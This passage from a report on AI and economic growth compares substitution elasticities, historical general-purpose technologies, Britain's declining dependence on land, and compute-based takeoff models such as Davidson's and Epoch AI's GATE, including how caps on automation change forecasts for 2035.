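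In chip research, the dampening can be strong. Suppose AI again does 20 percent of the work, but σ is 0.5. Increasing the number of AI workers tenfold then raises research effort by 22 percent, compared with 58 percent at σ = 1. AI's share of the cost falls from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent because AI work has become plentiful relative to human work. Doubling the AI workforce after that adds only about 1 percent to research effort, so the loop fades.

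Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the chip example, if the AI workforce grew tenfold, AI's share of costs would stay at 20 percent as long as its share of the tasks rose from 20 to 44 percent. If the workforce grew a hundredfold, AI would need to do 71 percent of the tasks. People would concentrate on fewer tasks, which also helps. Even if 5 percent of the tasks always needed people, AI's share of costs could stay at 20 percent until the AI workforce had grown more than 5,000-fold.

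The reply is sound in theory, but it requires automation to proceed far faster than it has in the past. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. At that pace, the AI workforce would grow tenfold in about two years, even without better algorithms. To keep up, AI would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks in chip research each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate for the whole private sector since 1950 has been 1.7 percent a year. AI might manage ten times the historical rate in some kinds of research, but the model cannot show that it will.

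Organizing so much research could also be difficult. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens when researchers are added faster than anyone can find ways to divide the work among them. A million AI researchers can't all test next month's chip if its design depends on this month's results. Economists infer the returns to research from periods when research effort grew slowly enough for organizations to adapt. The estimate of five doublings in chip performance may therefore be too high for a sudden, enormous increase in effort.

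### The evidence for σ

Economists have often estimated how easily capital as a whole can replace labor. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, which puts the average elasticity at 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval and of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young. In their model, these figures are upper limits for σ, because firms can move whole tasks from people to machines when labor becomes expensive, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves. All these estimates are below 1, but they imply very different gains from unlimited cognitive work, which would raise output by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and by about 158 percent at σ = 0.7.

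Computers' share of income is a second kind of evidence. If tasks substituted easily for one another, that share should have risen as computing became cheap and abundant. In US private business, it did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but it has since fallen to about 3 percent, as expected if σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti used data from 2024, before most of the current spending on AI data centers. A lasting rise since then would not by itself refute them, because computers' share can also rise when they take over new tasks.

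Only one of the estimates concerns AI directly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI coding tools with similarly active developers a year earlier, and measured output at each stage from writing code to releasing a finished program. With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases.

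In between, people have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the pattern fits a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In an article by MIT Sloan, they attribute the gap to human processes that had not changed. Demirer also says there that some of the bottlenecks are technical tasks that people have to do because AI is not good at them.

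The estimate is useful because it shows weak links holding back AI itself, in a field where AI is unusually capable. The gap it measures may be temporary. Quartz (2026) points out that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025, and that code written today may ship weeks or months later. Teams may still reorganize. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, so part of the difference between 17 and 1.3 may come from code that nobody needed. The study covers public projects and app stores but not the software that companies write for internal use.

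A low σ also doesn't show that a task will always need people, because σ measures how much a remaining human task matters and is little help in predicting how long it will remain. Demirer and colleagues found that human review limits the number of releases while people do the reviewing. If AI learned to review code reliably, that limit would disappear even if σ stayed at 0.25.

### Whether past machines are a guide to AI

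The σ in the task model describes how tasks fit together, whoever does them. A house needs both a roof and wiring, whether a person or a robot installs them. This is a reason to expect estimates of σ from earlier machines to apply to AI, at least at first. But AI could change σ by changing how the work is done. For example, factory-built wall panels with the cables already inside would reduce the need for an electrician on site. The existing estimates also come from modest changes in the mix of capital and labor, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in cognitive work is a large extrapolation.

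Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly challenge other parts of the model. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) calls their work a reasonable account of past growth but lists five ways AI might differ. Coey discusses an earlier version of the paper, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

Coey first argues that innovators would target the bottlenecks. In practice, scarce, expensive tasks attract inventors because automating them is profitable. The model captures part of this incentive, since firms adopt machines sooner where labor is expensive, but its research adds to one general stock of ideas that improves every task and cannot be directed at a particular bottleneck. This omission probably makes the simulated growth too slow, though profit alone does not make a task possible to automate.

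Second, the model treats all ideas alike. A better AI algorithm and a better tractor add to the same stock of ideas, so the model can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Davidson and colleagues model software, hardware and the rest of the economy separately, which is one reason they find faster growth.

Coey also doubts that numbers based on 40 or more years of data still apply. AI might make new ideas easier to produce by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, or make each unit of research effort worth more by helping them choose better experiments. Either change would increase Φ. Coey acknowledges that the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

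The fourth suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. The existing model already allows something similar, because capital can replace labor completely within a task. Modeling digital workers separately would matter mainly if they multiplied or improved faster than the rest of the capital stock. They would help most if they could do the bottleneck tasks, but people disagree about whether they could.

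Coey's last point bears most directly on human-dependent growth. In the model, machines replace people at a task but never help them do it. A nurse who works with AI might care for twice as many patients, even if no machine could do the job alone. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, and in the case where people always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent. If AI helped people improve by 3 percent a year instead, growth would settle at 3 percent while people stayed essential.

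The Bayesian Investor blogger accepts most of the model but rejects its timetable. The blogger expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at every task needed for economic growth, and general-purpose robots to arrive around the end of the decade. σ would then stop mattering much, because people would no longer do the tasks that limit growth. The blogger predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the version of the paper that the blog discusses, the fastest scenario uses a σ of 0.2 and reaches 13 percent.

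Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so the blogger is right that they miss the most recent progress in AI. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1 percent by 2030, as the forecast requires, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly 20 times the historical rate. The blogger's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, and that progress would have to extend to physical work. Even then, companies would have to build and install the robots, and the debate between Cotra and Lee showed that informed people disagree widely about how long that would take.

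The blog's author still expects weak links after 2030, but thinks most of them will be things like energy supply. An economy short of power stations could grow slowly even if it no longer needed any workers, so slow growth at any date is not evidence that people are still essential.

The economists generally expect large gains to arrive late. Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses Jones's work, similarly concludes that AI may advance rapidly and change a great deal while its effect on total growth looks modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades.

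Jones and Tonetti conclude that the flywheel eventually produces explosive growth unless some essential tasks must always go to people. Their computer version reaches double-digit growth in the 2040s even with a σ of 0.3. They and their critics therefore agree on more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. At that σ, growth in 2040 is just over 2 percent in the private business version and nearly 10 percent in the computer version. The two versions differ only in how fast machines improve and take over tasks.

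## Taking base rates from earlier general-purpose technologies

Earlier technologies offer some evidence on how fast machines improve and take over tasks. A forecaster can choose a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and work out how often or how quickly something happened in them, which is the base rate. For example, someone renovating a kitchen might check the builder's schedule against how long the neighbors' renovations took. For AI, economists usually choose general-purpose technologies, of which steam, electricity and computing are the best studied.

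### Three technologies on one scale

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth among its causes, to measure how much earlier general-purpose technologies contributed. A new technology can add to growth when workers get more of the new machines, when the machines become cheaper to make or run, and when firms find better ways to organize work around them. In Britain between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year, and income from steam engines was about 1.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year from the extra engines. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways, which ran on steam, added 0.26 points.

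The steam figures below come from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, and the other two come from Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*.

| Technology | Starting point | Largest measured effect | Wait | Contribution to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | About 80 years | 0.4 points |
| Electricity in the US | Edison's New York power station, 1882 | 1919–1929 | About 40 years | 1.0 points |
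| Computing in the US | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1996–2000 | About 25 years | 1.9 points |

The waits depend on the starting point. Computing's wait would be about 45 years if counted from the first commercial computers, around 1950. US statisticians also adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's contribution before 1995.

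Growth would not necessarily have been lower by these amounts without the technologies. A mill owner who could not buy a steam engine might have bought a water wheel. Jones suggests that great inventions like these may have kept US growth from slowing. AI could be the latest of them.

### Steam and Engels' pause

Watt's engine spread slowly because it burned so much coal. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines later cut coal use per horsepower by 60 percent, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870. Steam caught up with water as a source of power only around 1830, and even in 1870 mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. Crafts finds that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth before 1830.

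Workers' pay also rose slowly. Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners, and the historian Robert Allen later named the period Engels' pause. Allen estimated that the labor share fell from 56 percent in 1770 to 44 percent in 1860. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) used newer data and found almost no change, from 61 to 60 percent, with a dip to 56 percent around 1800.

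Allen and Crafts disagree mainly because they used different prices to adjust wages for inflation. Suppose a spinner's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of yarn halves. The spinner can buy no more bread than before, but the mill owner has to sell twice as much yarn to pay the wage. Allen used the prices of what workers bought. Crafts used the prices of what Britain produced, which are the right ones for calculating the labor share. Most other estimates, including a later one by Allen, also put the mid-century labor share between 55 and 65 percent.

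By Crafts's figures, real wages rose only 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, but output per worker rose only 16 percent, so there was little growth to share. By 1840 the gap had widened, with real wages up 27 percent since 1770 and output per worker up 44 percent. The gap then narrowed again.

Averages hid severe losses for some workers. When machines took over spinning, cheap yarn increased demand for handloom weavers. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom took over weaving. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 remained. Pay had risen by 1805 because weavers were the bottleneck, and the rise didn't indicate that a machine would soon remove that bottleneck.

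### Electricity and the factory floor

The economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took four decades to have a large effect. As *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Their buildings still worked, so replacing them did not pay. In the 1920s, more factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work rather than around a shaft.

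David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link this new kind of factory to a surge in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1919, and by 5.3 percent a year in the following decade. Crafts uses their estimate that individual motors accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the later figure. Without that reorganization, electricity would have added about 0.3 points a year to growth in the whole economy in the 1920s, instead of 1.0.

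The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that average wages soared as factories electrified, but new limits on immigration had also made workers scarcer. Electricity evidently caused no lasting fall in labor's share of income, since American factories had run on it for decades by 1957, when Kaldor described that share as roughly stable.

### Computing, the Solow paradox and the J-curve

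In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts replies that economists had expected too much too soon. Between 1974 and 1990 computing was already adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to US growth, more than steam ever added in Britain. Its contribution was hard to notice because computers were still a small part of the economy's equipment.

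The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer another explanation, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people has 10 of them spend two years redesigning its work around new software. Its sales fall by 10 percent and its payroll stays the same, so its measured productivity drops. National accounts mostly leave out what those 10 people are building, because nobody sells it. When the new system is ready, sales jump and the statistics overstate the improvement, because they left out the investment behind it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J. Weak productivity figures early in AI's spread could therefore mean that firms are investing in reorganization, or that AI is not very useful to them.

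When a technology's price falls, its share of income can also understate how much people use it. By Jones's figures, computers' share of income in US private business has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent since 1985, because falling prices have offset the enormous growth in computing power. Suppose an economy with an income of $1,000 spends $40 on 40 units of computing. Years later, its income has doubled and it spends $60 on 40,000 units, at 0.15 cents each. Computing's share has fallen from 4 percent to 3 percent, while its use has grown a thousandfold. AI's share of the economy could stay just as small even if people used it for almost everything.

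Workers have done less well in the computer age than after electrification. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Kishtainy (2025) writes that real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late 20th century. Jones and Tonetti put the labor share in US private business at 58 percent in 2023, compared with an average of 65 percent since 1950. Computers are only one of several possible causes.

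### How much of growth since 1950 came from automation

Jones and Tonetti considered all machines together and asked what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. In their thought experiment, machines keep improving at the tasks they already did that year, but people keep doing everything else. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, leaving growth of about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent.

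The calculation uses a simple equation:

productivity growth = b + s × (m − p)

Here m and p are the yearly improvements of machines and people at their tasks, s is the capital share, and b is p plus growth from other sources. Since 1950, b has averaged about −0.1 percent, s has averaged 0.35, and machines have improved on average 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. These values give growth of about 1.2 percent a year. Machines kept taking over new tasks during this period, and s was 0.42 in 2023. If machines had been confined to their 1950 tasks, those tasks would have become so cheap that s would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, and further improvements in the machines would have added almost nothing to growth.

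The 87 percent figure is based on a σ of 0.3. At 0.1 the lost share of growth is 57 percent, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen.

The weakest part of the calculation is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines would have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people. They give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but their equation puts the minimum below 4 percent of the total. Repeating the same queries would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time, so historians should check the 87 percent figure before a forecaster relies on it.

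### What these precedents cannot show

Steam, electricity and computing all needed people to stoke the boilers, wire the factories and decide what the computers should calculate. These technologies also created new work. In Britain, the share of families that were lower-middle-class, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 9 percent in 1798 to 15 percent in 1846, while the working-class share hardly changed.

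These cases can therefore show how slowly growth arrives while people remain essential, but they are poor evidence of how often a technology ends that dependence. None of the three could have ended it, so it would be wrong to count them as failed attempts. There is also a selection effect, because if an earlier technology had made human work unnecessary, nobody would now be asking whether AI will.

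Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually. But if AI replaces human labor in most fields, the closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Land, one of the economy's main inputs, lost much of its importance during the Industrial Revolution.

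### How Britain came to depend less on land

Before industrialization, land limited nearly everything an economy could produce. In 1560, draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied 88 percent of the energy used in England and Wales, and all of them depended on land for pasture, crops or forest. By 1850, total energy use had grown 28-fold, and 92 percent of it came from coal, which takes very little land to mine for the energy it yields.

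Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate how much land mattered to output using the equation Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β), where Y is output, A is productivity, Z is land, K is capital and L is labor. The exponent α measures the importance of land. If α is 0.54, 10 percent more land raises output by about 5 percent.

They estimated α for the period before industrialization from the effects of the Black Death, which reached England in 1348. The sudden fall in population left more land for each survivor, and wages rose. The size of that rise shows how much the scarcity of land had held wages down. For the years after 1760, they added data on land rents and the capital stock. Population and capital were growing so fast that rents should have risen sharply if land had stayed as important as before. Rents rose only modestly, so α must have fallen. Their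 estimate drops from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860.

This changes the explanation for Britain's growth, because much of what looks like faster invention was the economy becoming less constrained by a shortage of land. With α held constant, productivity appears to have grown by 16 percent a decade after 1800. When Bouscasse and colleagues let α fall, the figure is only 5 percent.

It also helps explain Engels' pause. When land is scarce, each extra worker adds less output, so population growth pushes wages down. By their equations, a 10 percent larger population would have cut wages by about 6.5 percent in 1760 but only about 4 percent in 1860. Crafts calculates that, under the old relationship between population and wages, the population boom between 1770 and 1820 would have made wages about 25 percent lower. Wages rose instead, a sign that land scarcity was limiting them less than before.

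Bouscasse and colleagues mainly credit the steam engine, but steam can't explain the early part of the change. Land's share of national income fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 15 percent in 1830, about half of its total decline by 1860, while steam was still adding almost nothing to growth. Coal already supplied 79 percent of energy in England and Wales in 1800, when all of Britain had only 35,000 horsepower of steam engines. Most of that coal heated homes and workshops, replacing firewood. Britain also imported cotton and food grown on other countries' land, so its experience exaggerates how far the world had escaped the limit.

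Crafts's figures imply that inflation-adjusted rents rose by about 60 percent between 1800 and 1830, so landowners could easily have missed that land's share of income was falling. It fell in every decade from 1770 to 1860, but only because the rest of the economy grew faster. If human work followed the same path, wages could rise for decades while workers' share of income shrank. An analyst would learn more from that share than from wages, and perhaps more still from how much human work goes into AI's own supply chain.

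Even so, land remained essential. With α at 0.29, output in the equation is still zero without land, and people still had to eat. Britain's experience is a precedent for an essential input becoming much less scarce, which is compatible with growth that still depends on people.

Horses are a closer precedent for autonomous takeoff, since a modern economy would lose very little without them. They also show that the decline can come late. Draught animals in England and Wales supplied 46 percent more energy in 1850 than in 1800, even as steam power spread. Cars, trucks and tractors replaced nearly all working horses only in the 20th century. But the comparison is limited because people do thousands of kinds of work, and horses mostly pulled and carried things.

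### A base rate for 2035

Earlier general-purpose technologies suggest that AI's effect on growth will be modest in 2035, 13 years after the release of ChatGPT. At the same age, steam was adding about 0.01 percentage points a year to growth and computing about 0.7. Crafts has no estimate for electricity that early. AI could be quicker, since the wait before a technology's largest effect has shrunk from 80 years to 40 and then to 25. If AI's wait is about 15 years, its largest effect would begin in the late 2030s. Crafts also expected AI to have its effect sooner, according to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), because societies now spend more on research and AI can help improve itself.

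A forecaster also needs a probability that AI will be able to maintain and expand its own industrial base without human work by the end of 2035. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event hasn't happened in n years, the chance that it will happen in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). There are 257 years between Watt's patent and 2026, and nine remain until the end of 2035, so the chance is 9/267, or about 3 percent.

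Steam engines were never a serious attempt to replace people at everything, so the count of years could instead start in 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI. The chance is then 9/80, or about 11 percent. Starting with ChatGPT in 2022 gives 64 percent, but only because four years provide almost no data for the rule.

Land is in the reference class only because its importance fell, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of such a fall, but it does show how long one can take. Land's share of income shrank by about 1 percent of its value each year between 1770 and 1860. The table applies that pace to the US labor share, which was 58 percent in 2023.

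| Reference class | Assumption | Result for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | No end to dependence since 1769 | 3 percent chance that it ends |
| AI research | No end to dependence since 1956 | 11 percent chance that it ends |
| Land | Labor share falls as fast as land's did | Labor share of 51 percent |
| Land, ten times as fast | Labor share falls ten times as fast | Labor share of 16 percent |

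Changing the reference class raises the probability from 3 to 11 percent. Even if human work lost importance ten times as fast as land did, workers would still receive about a sixth of income in 2035, and output could depend on them completely. Lee's estimate of less than 10 percent within 20 years fits this history fairly well. Cotra forecasts that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036. That probability is more than four times the higher base rate, so most of the support for it has to come from evidence about AI itself.

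## Using compute-based forecasts

Most long-range forecasts that use evidence about AI itself start from computing power. AI has become more capable in a fairly regular way as developers have trained it with more computing power. A forecaster can therefore project how much computing power developers will have, estimate which tasks AI will be able to do, and calculate the effect on growth.

These models have a feedback loop like the one Davidson and colleagues describe, where extra output pays for more chips and research, but they add a step linking computing power to the tasks AI can do. The spending increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With more effective compute, developers can train AI that does a larger share of tasks and run more copies of it.

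Effective compute is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = spending × computations per dollar × software efficiency

Suppose a developer doubles its spending in a year, chips deliver 30 percent more computations per dollar, and better algorithms need only half as many computations for the same result. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 2 × 1.3 × 2, or 5.2. Researchers count computations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition. Epoch AI put the largest training run at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025.

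Prices and sales records show how much computing power a dollar buys. No comparable record shows what share of tasks AI can do with a given amount of effective compute, and that relationship largely determines when the models predict that people will stop being necessary.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if companies could profitably adapt their work to use the AI within a year. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* defines cognitive tasks broadly, so a plumber's include looking at the leak, choosing a repair and deciding on each movement.

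The model has two key inputs. Davidson's best guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, developers would need 10^32 FLOP to train AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and 10^36 FLOP for AI that could do them all. The second figure is 10,000 times the first, but Davidson considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

The evidence for this gap is weak, as Davidson acknowledges. The language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggest about 100-fold. The gap could exceed 100,000-fold if some tasks require AI to learn from projects that last months rather than exercises that last seconds.

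Davidson then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap. Without AI's help, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, and crossing would take about eight years. A more careful simulation gave 12 years without AI's help and five with it. The time is shorter with AI's help because AI speeds up research and raises the output available for investment. Davidson also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median was about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

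Tasks that AI can't yet do are weak links in this model. Davidson's setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.67. In a simplified version without capital, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by two to eight, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. The supply of machines and buildings also limits output. Davidson guessed that if unlimited AI did every cognitive task but nobody added any capital, output would rise only about sixfold.

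### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) presents a newer model by the research group Epoch AI. In this model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to benefit people most over time, whereas Davidson projected most investment from past trends. Building chips too quickly raises their cost, and 30 percent of the chip stock wears out each year.

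The share of tasks AI can do, f, depends on effective compute, C. With the default settings, f stays at its starting value, f₀, until C reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP. It then follows a straight line:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − 30.5) / 6

Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore automates another sixth of the tasks that people did at the start, and f reaches 1 at 10^36.5 FLOP. AI can also do harder tasks by working on them for longer, which by default can have the same effect as up to 300 times more training compute.

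*GATE* also treats unautomated tasks as weak links, with a default σ of about 0.6, but growth speeds up long before AI has automated every task. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating about 50 to 70 percent. In a more cautious version, developers capture less of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers never switch tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year in that version with 40 percent of tasks automated.

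People still do 60 percent of the tasks at that point, and growth stays human-dependent until AI takes over the last one.

The default results can't be used as dated forecasts. The planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output, and the model predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that prediction extremely unlikely. They recommend using the model for its qualitative results, such as how growth changes when the bottlenecks get worse.

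### Full automation as an assumption

In Davidson's model, full automation is certain once a training run is large enough. The published *Monte Carlo analysis* of the model gives an 89 percent probability of full automation before 2100. The other 11 percent covers cases in which effective compute grows too slowly to reach the requirement by then. The model leaves out the possibility that some tasks need people however much compute developers have, so the 11 percent doesn't include it.

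*GATE* also ends in full automation. Users can make the planner unsure whether AI will ever do more than, say, half of all tasks, and the planner then invests less. But in the technical paper, AI always passes the suspected limit and goes on to full automation, and the planner learns that the limit was wrong. Epoch AI kept the assumption of full automation because it wanted to study the transition to AI that can do everything. That is a reasonable purpose, but it means that the model's prediction of full automation is not evidence that it will happen.

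Reaching even "100 percent of tasks" in either model would not by itself pass the removal test for physical work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article announcing the model, acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, though in practice it would often need robots. In Davidson's model, AI that could do every cognitive task might know how to repair a power station but still need a person to carry out the repair.

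### Putting a ceiling on automation

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reports two experiments that change this part of Davidson's model. The first puts a permanent ceiling on the share of tasks AI can do. Laws could create such a ceiling. For example, state bar associations threatened the company DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have AI feed arguments to a lawyer in court. Taste could also create one, as when expensive buildings employ doormen even though automatic doors are common.

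| Ceiling on tasks AI can do | Peak growth per year | Length of double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 85 percent | No end |
| 95 percent | 71 percent | 47 years |
| 90 percent | 60 percent | 34 years |
| 80 percent | 44 percent | 14 years |
| 60 percent | 23 percent | 10 years |
| 40 percent | 12 percent | 5 years |
| 20 percent | 6 percent | None |

The simulated booms begin between 2037 and 2044. Those dates are based on 2023 inputs and are outdated, but the comparison between ceilings is still useful. With an 80 percent ceiling, growth passes Davidson's 30 percent threshold for explosive growth even though people remain essential forever.

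The boom ends because AI runs out of new tasks to take over. Growth then falls toward the rate at which people become more productive at their remaining tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations where people always keep some tasks. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) reaches the same result with a different model, in which scarce human work limits growth until machines can do a complex task from beginning to end.

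In Davidson's simplified formula, if AI does a share x of all tasks without limit, output rises by a factor of up to 1/(1 − x)^3. The maximum factor is about 125 if the ceiling on x is 80 percent, 16 if it is 60 percent, and 5 if it is 40 percent. With a ceiling of 20 percent, automation can only about double output, so growth can't stay explosive for long.

These limits also depend on σ, because the exponent in the formula is 1/(1 − σ). With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, a ceiling of 80 percent allows output to rise only tenfold, or about 18 percent a year over 14 years. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* similarly concludes that strong bottlenecks could plausibly prevent explosive growth if people had to keep 25 percent of tasks, for example because AI was too unreliable to work without supervision. The peak of 44 percent therefore depends on bottlenecks being fairly mild.

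The start of a boom would provide little evidence about the ceiling. In the simulations, double-digit growth starts in the same year with a ceiling of 95 percent as with no ceiling, and only one year later with a ceiling of 60 percent.

### A long tail of difficult tasks

In the second experiment, AI can eventually do every task, but some need far more compute than the rest. Robotics tasks might be among these, because researchers have found less regular gains from scale in robotics than in language. The table shows how many years pass between the start of double-digit growth and full automation.

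| Extra compute for the hardest tasks | 10 percent of tasks in the tail | 30 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 6 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| 1 million times | 9 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 1 billion times | 15 years | 24 years | 41 years |

Even the easiest version of the model, which has no tail, includes a five-year period in which the economy grows by more than 10 percent a year and still needs people. In the hardest version, that period lasts for most of a working life. When the tail is small but very difficult, growth can also peak before full automation, so a slowdown after a boom would not show that automation had stopped.

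The experiment gives a rough check on forecasts for 2035. If full automation comes five years after double-digit growth begins, that growth would have to begin by about 2030 for AI to reach full automation by the end of 2035. If there is a tail of 30 percent of tasks that need a million times more compute, double-digit growth would have had to begin in 2023, and it did not. A forecaster who expects dependence on people to end by 2035 has to believe that the tail is short, that AI will speed up its own research much more than Davidson assumed, or that AI companies will automate their own supply chain well before the rest of the economy.

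### Updating the compute trends

Compute has grown faster than Davidson expected. The world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months, or grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Davidson and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year, a threefold gain in efficiency. If the largest training run keeps its share of the world's chips, the two trends multiply its effective compute by about ten each year. In 2023, Davidson estimated that without AI's help, effective compute would grow by an average factor of about three a year.

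At the faster pace, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years instead of eight. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that extending recent trends in compute, investment and power should be the baseline for near-term forecasts. But the compute trend is hard to extend very far because spending would have to grow so quickly. Under Epoch AI's default settings, computations per dollar improve by about 28 percent a year, so a 3.3-fold annual increase in the stock of compute requires spending to grow about 2.5-fold. Starting from roughly $200 billion in 2024, Epoch AI's figure, spending would reach a tenth of 2024 world output around 2028. The trend will probably slow before then unless AI has already raised output a great deal.

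The time it takes to build chip factories is another limit. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 construction projects in which factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Companies that want chips from a new factory in late 2028 would normally have to start building it by the end of 2026. Construction records can therefore show about two years ahead whether chip supply is likely to keep up.

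Electricity is harder to include. Epoch AI's model caps computation based on the heat that chips give off, but the default cap is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, roughly a billion times what all the world's AI chips could do when Epoch AI set it. Data centers could run short of power stations or grid connections long before reaching that cap. The technical paper lists electricity as a constraint that the model doesn't fully capture and that could change its timing substantially. A forecaster can approximate this constraint by slowing the growth of compute from the year when new power supply is likely to fall short.

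The time needed to move data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, according to work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that *GATE* cites. More chips would not solve this, because some steps have to wait for others to finish. Better algorithms might, since the limit applies to the number of computations actually performed, not to effective compute.

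### Rerunning a model with people in it

A compute-based forecast is more informative when the forecaster runs the model again with a ceiling on automation. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the ceiling in its online model is the highest share of tasks that the planner considers possible to automate. If it is set to 80 percent, people keep the other 20 percent of tasks forever. The planner also invests less because of the ceiling, so the result reflects both lower investment and the bottleneck itself.

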